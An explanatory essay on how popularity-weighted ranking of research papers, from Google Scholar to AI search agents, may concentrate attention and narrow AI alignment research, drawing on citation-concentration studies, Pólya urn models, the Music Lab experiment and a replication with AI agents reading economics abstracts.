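# Ranking Papers by Popularity and the Risk of Narrowing AI Alignment Research

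## How papers are ranked by popularity, and why it may matter for alignment research

Popularity-weighted ranking means ordering research papers partly by how much attention they already have, measured by citations, downloads or votes. Academic search engines have worked this way for years. Many researchers now ask an AI assistant to search for them and get back a short list or a summary. Research agents (AI systems that search the literature, propose ideas and sometimes run experiments with little human direction) may act on such a list before a person sees it. If the ranking leans towards well-known papers, it could keep a field focused on the approaches that already dominate it. This matters for AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, because nobody yet knows which of its approaches will succeed.

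### Retrieving papers, then ordering them

A literature search usually has two steps. Retrieval pulls a few hundred or a few thousand candidates out of a corpus of millions, and reranking puts them in order. *Beyond Single-Score Ranking* (2026) explains that the models that judge relevance most precisely require too much computation to run on millions of documents, so a fast, rough method selects the candidates and a more precise model ranks only those.

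The search system in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), built for papers on the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, has the typical parts. Two retrievers search the abstracts. The first, BM25, scores each abstract by which of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. The second converts the query and abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can find papers that express the same idea in different words. The system merges the two lists of results, and a slower model then reads the query together with each candidate and reorders them. None of these steps uses citation counts.

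AI assistants often add a stage in the middle. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model writes keyword queries and sends them to several scholarly databases. The system then follows the reference lists of the papers it finds, up to three links deep. This can favor popular papers even without a ranking formula, because a paper cited by a hundred others can be found through any of them, while an uncited paper has to match the query's text. Reranking can't recover a paper missed at this stage, because it only reorders what retrieval has found.

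Designers can rank papers using several signals. Textual relevance is how well a paper fits the query, citation count measures the total attention it has received, and momentum is how fast that attention has grown recently. The venue (the journal or conference that published the paper) and the author's record and affiliation can be called authority metadata, because they describe the paper's standing rather than its content. Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, describe academic search engines as balancing relevance, popularity, recency and the user's preferences, though the companies that run them mostly keep the formulas private. Builders of AI search tools disagree about which signals to use. The reranking prompt in *SPAR* (2025) instructs the model to favour prestigious venues and much-cited authors, while *OpenNovelty* (2026)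 leaves out citations and venue on purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tool orders its candidates by this rule, with every quantity running from 0 to 1:

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.3 × citation percentile + 0.2 × momentum percentile

| Paper | Relevance | Citation percentile | Momentum percentile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.350 + 0.285 + 0.180 = 0.815 |
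| Obscure | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.475 + 0.060 + 0.020 = 0.555 |

The famous paper scores much higher, although the obscure one fits the query better. Even with a perfect relevance of 1, the obscure paper would reach only 0.58, still below the famous paper's score. If the famous paper's relevance fell to 0.2, it would still score 0.565. For the obscure paper to rank first, relevance would need a little over 75% of the total weight, assuming the two popularity terms keep their proportions.

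Even when relevance has half the weight, citations can affect the order more because they vary more among the papers being ranked. Retrieval has already removed the irrelevant papers, so the remaining papers' relevance scores will often be close together, while their citation percentiles can range over the whole scale.

The order in which papers are listed also affects how often they are cited. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) reviews work on position bias, the tendency to click on items near the top of a list regardless of their relevance. In one eye-tracking study of Google's results, people looked at the first and second items about equally often but clicked the first far more. Researchers then cite the papers they found at the top, and those citations push the papers higher in the next search. The eye-tracking evidence comes from general web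 search, but Färber and colleagues assume that people behave similarly on Google Scholar and PubMed.

### Cumulative advantage

Sociologists described this kind of loop decades before academic search engines existed. Robert K. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who kept telling her that famous scientists got too much of the credit for joint work, and for discoveries that an unknown colleague had made independently. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more. He linked it to a wider principle, cumulative advantage, by which an early lead in attention or resources brings more of the same. (Later researchers gave the process a mathematical form and tested it in an artificial music market.)

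Merton also saw the effect as a way of coping with too much to read. Studies he cited found that any one chemist read about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read. A known name helps such readers choose, and it helps an important result from an established scientist spread quickly. But relying on names can also lead people to overlook good work. The Royal Society rejected John Waterston's paper on the velocity of molecules, later a classic, as "nothing but nonsense". A committee of the British Association turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from the manuscript, then discovered its merits after learning he had written it. Merton could not say how often editors and referees behave like this, and he admitted that the evidence was largely anecdotal.

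### What alignment research is, and why it is awkward to rank

Alignment researchers share a goal, but their methods differ widely. Some train models on feedback, adjusting a model towards outputs that people, or other models standing in for them, rate highly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Agent foundations researchers work mainly on mathematical and philosophical questions, such as what an agent or a goal is, and hope the answers will hold for systems far more capable than today's.

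These approaches differ greatly in size. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs. It lists 44 research outputs for sparse coding, a single branch of interpretability, and 10 for agent foundations. Conference papers are also unevenly distributed. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,182 on AI safety, a somewhat broader category than alignment. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) and alignment training made up 72% of those, while agent foundations accounted for 37 papers.

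Most papers in this literature have had little time to collect citations, so ranking them by total citations will largely rank them by age. Silva and Oduro counted 34 papers from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025, so 2025 accounted for 59% of the six-year total.

Much of the work also never reaches a conference. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review limited to peer-reviewed research, leaves out preprints as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that it calls central platforms for parts of the community. The large laboratories run blogs for similar material. OpenAI's *Hello World* invites ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carries research notes and early findings that its team would not write up as full publications. A commenter on *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* wrote that their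 own team mostly posts informal work straight to the two forums. Forum posts have votes, while conference papers have a venue and citations, and there is no agreed way to compare these measures. When Arb Research's reviewers looked for published criticism of each approach, they searched forum backlinks as well as Google Scholar, according to their *Methodology* page.

Researchers also disagree about which problems matter. The review's website, also titled *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, sorts research agendas by the core problem they might help with, using a list it presents as one particular view of the field. It matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist being shut down or modified. Readers will see that ratio as neglect of corrigibility or as about right depending on how central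 they think the problem is, and citation counts cannot settle who is correct.

### Paradigms and entrenchment

The word "paradigm" in its modern sense comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that adherence to a paradigm drives science in its normal periods and that the paradigm supplies the puzzles scientists work on. Kuhn used the word in several ways. The broadest, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. Here, "paradigm" means a shared set of problems, methods and standards of success that organises a field.

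Kuhn had physics and chemistry in mind, and alignment may not have a paradigm at all. Many contributors to the forums call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that no one framework has won general acceptance, though others reject the label. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) does identify a dominant paradigm of value. Its search for evidence starts from four canonical "seed papers", chosen by expert judgement and for having more than 1,000 citations each on Google Scholar. Three of the four have human feedback or human preferences in their titles. This selection rule is a sensible way to find the dominant view, but an AI assistant that used it to answer a newcomer's question about what alignment research is would present the dominant view as if it were the whole field.

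A dominant paradigm is entrenched only if its existing popularity keeps its share of attention higher than its merits justify. Training on feedback may be popular because it works on the models people use, in which case its popularity is deserved. Showing entrenchment requires a measure of merit that does not depend on attention, and alignment research has very few such measures.

### The worry as four claims

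The argument that ranking by popularity will narrow alignment research is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. AI assistants favour papers that are already popular.
2. This narrows what a whole community reads.
3. What drops out of view includes valuable ideas.
4. Nothing else corrects the loss.

A skewed list does little harm if the reader's colleagues find their papers in other ways. Dunivin and Smaldino compare academic search to ants laying scent trails. Each ant follows the strongest trail and strengthens it, until the whole colony walks one narrow path. Research agents could speed up this convergence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four "librarian" agents compile a single survey of earlier methods, and five automated researchers all start from it, so an omission in the survey affects all five.

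The UK's AI Security Institute makes the fullest argument for the claim that nothing corrects the loss. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiment and a better theory forced them to drop it. They argue that alignment lacks a safe version of that process, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the mistake. They also say that human judgement is systematically flawed when assessing whether a body of research is broad enough. However, their subject is mistaken safety assessments, and applying the argument to papers that a search tool ranked too low requires a further step.

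Even if research had clearly narrowed, the ranking rule would be only one possible cause. A language model may also have learned in training to favor well-known work, whatever ranking rule it is given. An agent told to raise a benchmark score will tend to choose methods that raise it. Funders, laboratories and conferences were already steering researchers towards some topics and away from others before any of these tools existed.

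### The case for popularity

Citation counts are easy to look up and carry some information about a paper's quality. The Nobel laureates Merton described often scrapped papers that fell short of their own standards, so a familiar name was some evidence of a paper's quality. Dunivin and Smaldino want search engines to let users reduce the weight given to popularity, but they acknowledge that attention may be concentrated on a few papers because of real differences in quality.

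They also grant that shared references help large groups of scientists coordinate, which is valuable in a young field. Two teams that have read the same dozen papers can compare results and spot each other's errors. If every team starts from its own obscure reading list, the teams spend much of their effort explaining their terms and ideas to each other.

It is less clear how much citation counts help a tool that already matches papers by their text. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports a test of how well a system could predict which papers were cited in review articles. Adding citation count or recency to a text-based ranking generally made the predictions worse. The test measured agreement with the review writers' choices, not the quality of the papers, so it doesn't show whether popularity is a sign of merit. It does suggest that, among papers on similar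 topics, the review writers had no strong preference for famous ones, which is mildly reassuring about human readers.

The most hopeful argument is that a language model can read every abstract in a field, whereas Merton's chemist got through half of 1% of the literature and had to rely on reputation. The model can also read an uncited forum post as easily as a classic. Dunivin and Smaldino sketch an assistant that a researcher could ask to rank little-cited papers from outside the usual disciplines higher. The fair comparison is with what people read now, and by that standard such a tool might well widen attention. In 2025, however, Arb Research found that automated searches missed many papers and left systematic gaps, and the reviewers ended up going through the filtered links by hand.

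## Google Scholar and the concentration of citations

Google Scholar launched in 2004, so researchers have had two decades of popularity-weighted search. *Will a Facebook-style news feed aid discovery or destroy serendipity?* (Matthews, 2021) cites a 2017 study in which two-thirds of early-career researchers in the United States named Google Scholar as their top source of scholarly information. If ranking by citations narrows what a whole community reads, citation records should show some sign of it by now. Several teams have looked, and they disagree about what the records show.

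### What Google discloses, and what outsiders inferred

Google Scholar says it ranks documents by their full text, venue, author, and "how often and how recently" other scholarly works have cited them. An earlier description (Google Scholar, 2007) mentioned how often but not how recently, so Google has since added something close to momentum, at least to its public description. It has never published the weights. Google says it keeps its ranking factors private because spammers would use them to push poor documents up the list.

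Outsiders have therefore tried to infer the ranking method from the search results. Beel and Gipp (2009), in *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, wrote a program that sent 20 queries to the site in October 2008, ten searching full texts and ten searching titles, and recorded the position and citation count of 19,612 results. Highly cited articles clustered near the top, and they concluded that citation count was the most heavily weighted factor. It looked like practically the only factor for the query "Dell", but the pattern was weaker for "childhood", so something else was also affecting the order.

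The title was another factor. The search term appeared in the titles of 86% of the top ten results but only 26% of the last ten. Repeating a term in the body of an article made no visible difference. Author names also counted. The first result for "white LED" was a history of the Federalists by Leonard D. White, whom the site had listed as "LED White". The top results were not older, although Beel and Gipp had expected them to be because older papers have had longer to collect citations. They guessed that Google was boosting recent papers to offset the Matthew effect. They called the study a rough overview based on small samples, and advised readers that Google Scholar was better for finding standard literature than "gems" or dissenting views.

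In *Received citations as a main SEO factor of Google Scholar results ranking*, Rovira, Guerrero-Solé and Codina (2018) later searched without keywords, using only author, year, publication or the "cited by" link. With no keywords to match against the text, only external signs of a paper's standing could affect the order. The team ran 25 searches of each kind, collected 100,000 results between October 2016 and February 2017, and compared Google's order with an ordering by citation count. Spearman's correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, exceeded 0.9 for all four kinds of search.

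That figure shows that citations dominate the ranking when relevance plays no part, but a normal search has keywords, and this design can't measure how much citations matter relative to them. The correlation also doesn't reveal how much weight the formula gives to citations. Well-known authors and prestigious journals collect more citations, so a ranking that rewarded those directly would resemble a citation ranking too. *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* (Martin-Martin, Orduna-Malea and colleagues, 2018) used a generic query filtered by year for 1950 to 2013 and found a weaker correlation of −0.67 between a document's citations and its position (negative because the best position has the lowest number). It also found that documents in the language of the user's interface ranked higher than their citations would suggest.

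The tests agree on the main point that Google Scholar favoured papers that were already popular, and Google's own description supports this. Google can change the ranking formula without telling anyone, so this may no longer be true. It is much harder to establish whether the ranking has narrowed what researchers read and cite.

### Evans's case that going online narrowed science

The best-known argument that Google Scholar concentrated citations is about online journals in general. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, the sociologist Evans (2008) combined citation records from 1945 to 2005 with a directory showing when each journal's back issues became available online. The combined data covered 34 million articles. His regression models compared each journal or subfield only with itself over time, so that a permanently famous journal could not distort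 the result. They also adjusted for the year, the length of the citing articles and the number of references in them.

Evans found that as more back issues went online, researchers cited newer and fewer articles. He estimated that fifteen more years of online back issues would lower the average age of a cited article from 5.6 years to below 4.5, and that five more years of both free and commercial access would cut the number of distinct articles cited in an average journal from 600 to 200. Ten more years of commercial access also raised his index of citation concentration within a journal by nearly 20%, although free access slightly lowered it.

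These are estimates of what would have happened otherwise. The actual number of distinct articles cited went up every year from 1965 to 2005, as the literature grew. Evans claims it would have gone up more if the journals had stayed on paper.

His explanation is that a reader leafing through a printed volume passes many articles that have little to do with the one they came for, and some of those turn out to be useful. Someone who searches online skips them, and someone who follows hyperlinks from paper to paper quickly learns which earlier work the field considers important. "Findings and ideas that do not become consensus quickly will be forgotten quickly," he wrote. People now have the same worry about AI assistants replacing search engines that he had about online search replacing printed volumes.

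His result is hard to apply to ranking for two reasons. First, publishers did not put journals online at random, so a journal may have been changing in other ways when its archive appeared, and comparing it with its own past does not remove that problem. Second, the data stop in 2005, one year after Google Scholar opened, and most of the searches behind these citations were done in other databases. Many of those listed the newest papers first, which could by itself explain the newer citations.

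### The evidence that citations spread out

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) responded to Evans within months in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They counted citations to more than 27 million papers and measured concentration in three ways.

Of the papers published in 2005, about 80% in medicine and 60% in the natural sciences and engineering had at least one citation within two years, compared with roughly half of all papers in the early 1970s. Citations were also spreading across more papers. In medicine, the share of papers that accounted for 80% of all citations rose from 24% in 1990 to 33% in 2005. Over the same period, it rose from 19% to 28% in the social sciences and from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend, perhaps because scholars there mostly cite books.

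Their third measure was the one Evans had used, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use to judge whether a few firms control a market. It is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of all citations. This index also fell over the century, but it falls almost automatically when a literature grows. If citations are spread perfectly evenly, it is 0.01 for 100 papers and 0.001 for 1,000. Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that the decline reflected the growing number of papers, so the other two measures are better evidence for their view.

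They concluded that Evans had found either a marginal effect or an artefact. They reasoned that if going online narrowed citation as strongly as he estimated, citations overall should have become more concentrated once most journals were online, but they had become less so. Yet their data did not record which journals were online, as they admitted, so they could not test his claim directly. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a publishing blog, sensibly observed that both results fit a plausible theory. People copy each other's choices, which concentrates attention, but they also take whatever is easiest to find, which spreads attention when search makes more papers easy to find. Citations could have spread out for other reasons while online access slowed the spread.

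### Are researchers citing older papers?

In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Google engineers Verstak, Acharya and colleagues (2014) measured the share of citations that went to papers at least ten years old, using English-language articles published from 1990 to 2013 in 261 subject categories. The share rose from about 28% to 36% overall, and increased in 231 of the categories. In computer science, which includes most alignment research, it rose from about 20% to 28%. Growth was roughly twice as fast in the second half of the period, when publishers digitised most of their archives and search tools began listing the most relevant papers first instead of the newest.

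Verstak and colleagues saw this as good news because valuable old work was no longer getting lost on library shelves. They said their results directly contradicted Evans, who had found citations getting newer. In a blog post for Google Scholar's tenth anniversary, Verstak (2014) credited the change to wider access to archives and to relevance-ranked search, which Google itself provides.

*Back to the past* (2016) gives a less cheerful reading of the same trend. It suggests that Google Scholar partly caused it, because the site favours the most cited documents and its users rarely look beyond the first page. Highly cited papers are often old, so they would keep collecting citations for longer than they otherwise would. The timing only partly supports this hypothesis. Google Scholar may have strengthened the trend, but it can't have started it. According to Verstak and colleagues, the growth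 sped up after 1999, about five years before Google Scholar existed, and they cite earlier work in which the useful life of papers had been lengthening since the 1970s.

The trend may not need a behavioural explanation. Discussing the Google study on a mailing list for specialists in citation data, Eric (2014, *Growing Impact of Older Articles*) quoted an earlier mathematical paper. That paper proved that the average age of references rises over time in a simple model where the literature grows exponentially.

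The age of references is also weak evidence about narrowing. The average age would rise whether researchers were rediscovering thousands of forgotten papers or returning to the same twenty classics.

### How the measures can give opposite answers

How concentrated citations appear can depend heavily on the measure used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field publishes ten papers a year, and each year's papers receive 100 citations in total. In the earlier year, five papers get 20 citations each and five get none. In the later year, one paper gets 37 and the other nine get 7 each. The table includes the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper has them all.

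| Measure | Earlier year | Later year | Citations appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers cited at least once | 50% | 100% | more spread out |
| Share of citations held by the top paper | 20% | 37% | more concentrated |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.20 | 0.18 | more spread out |
| Gini, counting uncited papers | 0.50 | 0.27 | more spread out |
| Gini, leaving out uncited papers | 0 | 0.27 | more concentrated |

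All five rows are correct. Fewer papers go unnoticed, but the gap between the leading paper and the rest grows. The second row matters most to someone worried about entrenchment, because a field can cite nearly every paper once and still organise its work around a handful of them.

The trend in citation concentration also reverses in real data when uncited papers are left out. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, analysed papers from 1980 to 2020 in a fixed set of journals. They calculated the Gini coefficient both forward, from the citations each year's papers later received, and backward, from the papers each year's references cited. Concentration fell by 5 to 8% with both methods when they counted uncited papers, but rose by 4 to 7% with the backward method when they excluded them.

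Kozlowski and colleagues prefer to include uncited papers when measuring concentration, and conclude that citations are increasingly spread out. Most of the decline in concentration comes from the least-cited papers. Across the whole database, the share of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010, which they link to the growing role of Asia and Europe in research. They also found that concentration fell mainly from 1990 until some point between 2005 and 2010, and has since levelled off or risen, depending on the method. Google Scholar was in wide use during this later period, which suggests a possible connection, but much else changed in the same years.

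The results are less reassuring when citations are counted by author. Kozlowski and colleagues report that Nielsen and Andersen (2021) found the most-cited 1% of authors hold a growing share of all citations, even after allowing for the growth in publications and longer reference lists. This is compatible with the results for papers because an author's total also depends on how many papers they write and how many they co-author. Leading scientists can therefore gain a larger share of citations without any single paper becoming more dominant.

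### Large fields, and what more papers might do

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) found in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that when a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already well cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changes less. They argue that readers with too much to get through fall back on well-known works, and that with so many new ideas appearing at once, few get enough attention to build a following.

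This can be true even if Kozlowski and colleagues are right that citations are spreading across more papers. More papers means more reference lists, so more obscure papers get a first citation, while the most cited works stay at the top.

If AI greatly increases the number of papers, Chu and Evans's result implies that a field's best-known works would become harder to displace, even if nobody changed a ranking formula. This could happen in alignment research, because its conference literature has already grown quickly. The prediction assumes that the readers are people with limited time. An AI system that read every new paper would not need to fall back on famous ones, but one that read only the first twenty search results would be in much the same position as an overloaded scientist, and would depend even more on the search engine's ranking.

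### How much of this is due to ranking?

Dunivin and Smaldino consider academic search generally effective, because citations guide later researchers to useful work, much as scent trails guide ants. But they think search engines rely too heavily on popularity. Well-known papers are a safe choice for search companies, since few users complain about seeing them and nobody notices when a better-suited paper is missing. Over time, a keyword becomes tied to a small set of papers. Dunivin and Smaldino want to reduce this inequality, not eliminate it. Their essay offers no new data, and the studies of citation records do not settle whether relying on popularity has done the damage they describe.

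Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Wolverhampton, told Matthews that academic search engines worsen the tendency to cite papers because they are highly cited, "but they have not created it". That seems a fair guess, but the available evidence isn't enough to tell how much they worsen it. None of the researchers in this dispute randomised the ranking. They compared years, journals and fields instead. Over the same decades, publishers digitised their archives, reference lists grew longer, the number of papers published each year nearly tripled, and more of them came from Asia. Good papers also tend to rank high and attract citations because they are good, so rank and citations would be correlated even if nobody looked at the ranking. To isolate the ranking's effect, someone would have to give randomly chosen groups of researchers different orderings of the same papers and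 compare what they read and cited.

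## The Music Lab experiment and its repeat with AI readers

An experiment on popularity needs several separate groups of readers, all starting from the same point. If readers follow popularity, a lead that arises by chance can last, and nobody can tell from a single history whether the leading paper was better or just luckier. The same problem arises with only two papers in Pólya's urn, a standard mathematical model of cumulative advantage.

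### How a chance lead can last

Suppose that papers A and B are equally good and start with one count each. Each reader picks one paper with a probability equal to its share of the counts, which adds one to its count. The first reader is equally likely to pick either. If the first reader picks A, the counts become 2 to 1 and the second reader picks A with probability 2/3. If the second reader also picks A, the counts become 3 to 1 and the third reader picks A with probability 3/4. The chance that the first three readers all pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 if readers ignore the counts.

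| Picks for A among the first three readers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers follow the counts | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Readers choose independently | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The top row stays flat however many readers there are. After n readers, any particular sequence with k picks for A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the picks. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that A has k picks is 1/(n + 1) for every k. As more readers arrive, A's share approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is the main theorem about this urn, which *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) traces back to the 1920s. With independent readers, A's share would approach one half.

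If 100 readers choose independently, there is a 96% chance that each paper gets between 40 and 60 picks. If they follow the counts, the chance is only 21%, and about half the time one of these two equally good papers gets at least three-quarters of the picks. With independent readers, the chance of a split that uneven is less than one in a million.

Early picks matter most because the counts are still small. One more pick doubles a count of 1 but barely changes a count of 1,000. In the long run, the paper that gets the first pick has a three-in-four chance of finishing ahead.

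### Following popularity more or less strongly

Real readers may not respond to counts in exact proportion. A more general version of the model gives each paper a weight:

weight = attractiveness × count^β

The next reader picks each paper with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The exponent β measures how strongly readers follow popularity. They ignore it when β is 0 and follow it proportionally when β is 1. If one of two equally attractive papers has twice the other's count, its chance of getting the next pick is 59% when β is 0.5, 67% when it is 1 and 80% when it is 2.

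Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, work out how such processes behave in the long run. The table applies their results to two equally attractive papers and to a pair in which one paper is 10% more attractive than the other.

| β | Equally attractive papers | One paper 10% more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half each | Better paper gets 52% |
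| 0.5 | Half each | Better paper gets 55% |
| 1 | Any split is equally likely | Better paper's share approaches 100% |
| 2 | One paper, decided by chance, gets every pick from some point on | Either paper can take over in this way |

When readers follow popularity less than proportionally, the effect of early luck fades. When they follow it proportionally, the better paper eventually wins, though this can take an extremely long time and its reward is far out of proportion to its small advantage. Only a more than proportional response can keep the worse paper ahead permanently. A search tool that sorts by citations might produce such a response even if its users never look at citation counts, because it puts the leading paper where people are most likely to click.

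### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested the process on people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website called the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs from a menu of song and band names, rated each song as they listened, and could then download it for free.

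The site randomly assigned each participant either to an independent group, which saw no download counts, or to one of eight "worlds". People in a world saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and no information passed between worlds. Each of the two experiments had about 700 people in every world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first experiment listed the songs in random order, and the second put the most downloaded song at the top.

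The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the sum of the differences in downloads between every pair of songs, counting each pair once, divided by the number of songs times the total downloads. For four songs with 0, 0, 2 and 6 downloads, the differences add up to 20, and dividing by 4 × 8 gives 0.63. The team also measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds.

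In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. They were also less predictable, so a song could be a hit in one world and do poorly in another. The increases in inequality and unpredictability were both larger in the second experiment. The songs most popular in the independent group never did very badly and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

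That last comparison is weaker than the others because the site did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second were female, and the menu changed from a grid to a single column. But the main findings do not seem to depend on a teenage audience. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, reran the sorted version with 2,930 mostly older participants and got similar results.

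They suggest that people follow the crowd partly to cope with too many choices, as Merton's scientists did, and partly because they enjoy having heard the same songs as their friends. The median participant in the 2006 experiments played just one song, so anything that drew attention to a song on the menu could greatly affect how often it was played.

### False popularity, and how songs recover from it

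*Leading the Herd astray* tested whether false popularity could become real. Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity ranking and showed the false version to participants in a market of 12,207 people. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with the false ranking, but the songs that people liked most when choosing independently eventually recovered.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt) explains how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but if enough people choose what they think is best, the better option becomes somewhat more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. The original Music Lab data fit this account. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of the downloads in each of the 16 worlds.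 In 15 of them, the later half matched the independent group's preferences more closely.

This is encouraging if you worry about entrenchment, but it depends on people trying unpopular options and judging them well. A listener can do that with a song in a few minutes. Finding out whether an obscure research paper is right takes much longer, so correction may be slower in science.

### AI readers and economics papers

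Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted the Music Lab to academic reading. The readers were 1,000 AI agents, each a fresh run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no memory of the others. Every agent received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and chose which ones to read in full. It could choose any number, including none. The prompt did not list authors or citation counts. (Other experiments alter an author's or journal's prestige instead.)

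The agents worked in ten communities of 100, one after another within each community. In five communities, each agent saw how many earlier agents in its community had chosen each paper, while agents in the other five saw nothing about others' choices. Paper order was random but matched across the two conditions, so the 30th agent in a community with counts saw the same order as the 30th agent in its counterpart without them.

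| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers chosen at least once in the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Average difference between two communities | 7.3% | 10.6% |

The last row gives the share of one community's choices that would have to move to other papers to match another community's distribution.

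Agents who saw counts chose fewer papers and agreed more about which ones. When agents saw counts, a typical paper in the core group that received 80% of the choices was on about 87% of their lists, compared with 61% when they did not. Each condition had only five communities, but every community with counts had a higher Gini coefficient than every community without them. If counts had no effect, such complete separation would occur less than 1% of the time.

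The rise in the Gini coefficient is harder to explain. An agent that decides to read fewer papers will probably drop the ones it was least sure about, which raises concentration even if it ignores which papers the others chose. Chupilkin tried to allow for the shorter lists by randomly deleting choices until every community had 1,404. The gap in the Gini coefficient remained, so the smaller total did not cause it. But random deletion removes favourites and marginal papers in the same proportion, whereas an agent shortening its own list would probably drop the marginal ones first. A third group of agents, told to choose about 14 papers each without seeing counts, would help show whether the shorter lists caused the rise.

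Early luck also mattered. In communities with counts, a paper that was ten percentage points more popular than usual among the first ten agents was about three points more popular among the other 90. Without counts, almost none of the early advantage remained. Under the proportional urn model with two equal papers, more than eight of the ten points would persist on average. Less persisted in the experiment, seemingly because the agents' own preferences led them back towards the papers they would have chosen anyway.

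### A head start of five

A second experiment directly tested the effect of early popularity. Chupilkin took 20 moderately popular papers, each chosen by 10% to 70% of the agents who saw no counts, and created ten pairs of new communities, with ten agents in each community. For each pair, the 20 papers were randomly split into two groups of ten. In one community, the first group started with a count of five and the second started at zero. In the other community, the starting counts were reversed. The agents could still choose from all 114 papers.

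Agents chose a paper 60.00% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% when it did not. The difference was 45.55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.20 to 49.90, and was positive in all ten pairs. It was slightly larger among the last five agents than the first five, so the advantage did not fade within these short histories. The papers were the same in both conditions, so their quality can't explain the difference.

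Part of the effect's size comes from the design. The first agent in each community saw ten papers with five selections each and 104 with none, including papers that agents would normally have chosen almost every time. Real citation counts rarely differ so starkly. The unboosted papers also competed with ten boosted ones, which may have pushed their 14.45% below what it would have been without any head starts. The experiment left out papers that almost no agent wanted, so it does not show whether a head start could make those papers popular. It still provides strong evidence that a meaningless lead can change what AI agents choose to read.

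### Shared taste without any counts

Choices were concentrated even in the communities that saw no counts. Their Gini coefficient was 0.753, compared with about 0.13 if each agent had chosen 17 papers at random. Of the 114 papers, 24 did not appear on any of 500 agents' lists, although every agent had received every abstract.

The agents agreed because they were all the same model. They could not have copied each other, since they had no information about each other's choices. Shared model taste differs from social influence, in which seeing other readers' choices changes one's own. The two can produce similar-looking reading lists, but hiding the counts removes only social influence.

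Adding counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already had. When Chupilkin ranked the papers by how often agents chose them, the rankings with and without counts were nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.953. One paper was on all 1,000 lists. Counts made the popular papers more popular and pushed many others off the lists altogether, but the papers at the top stayed largely the same.

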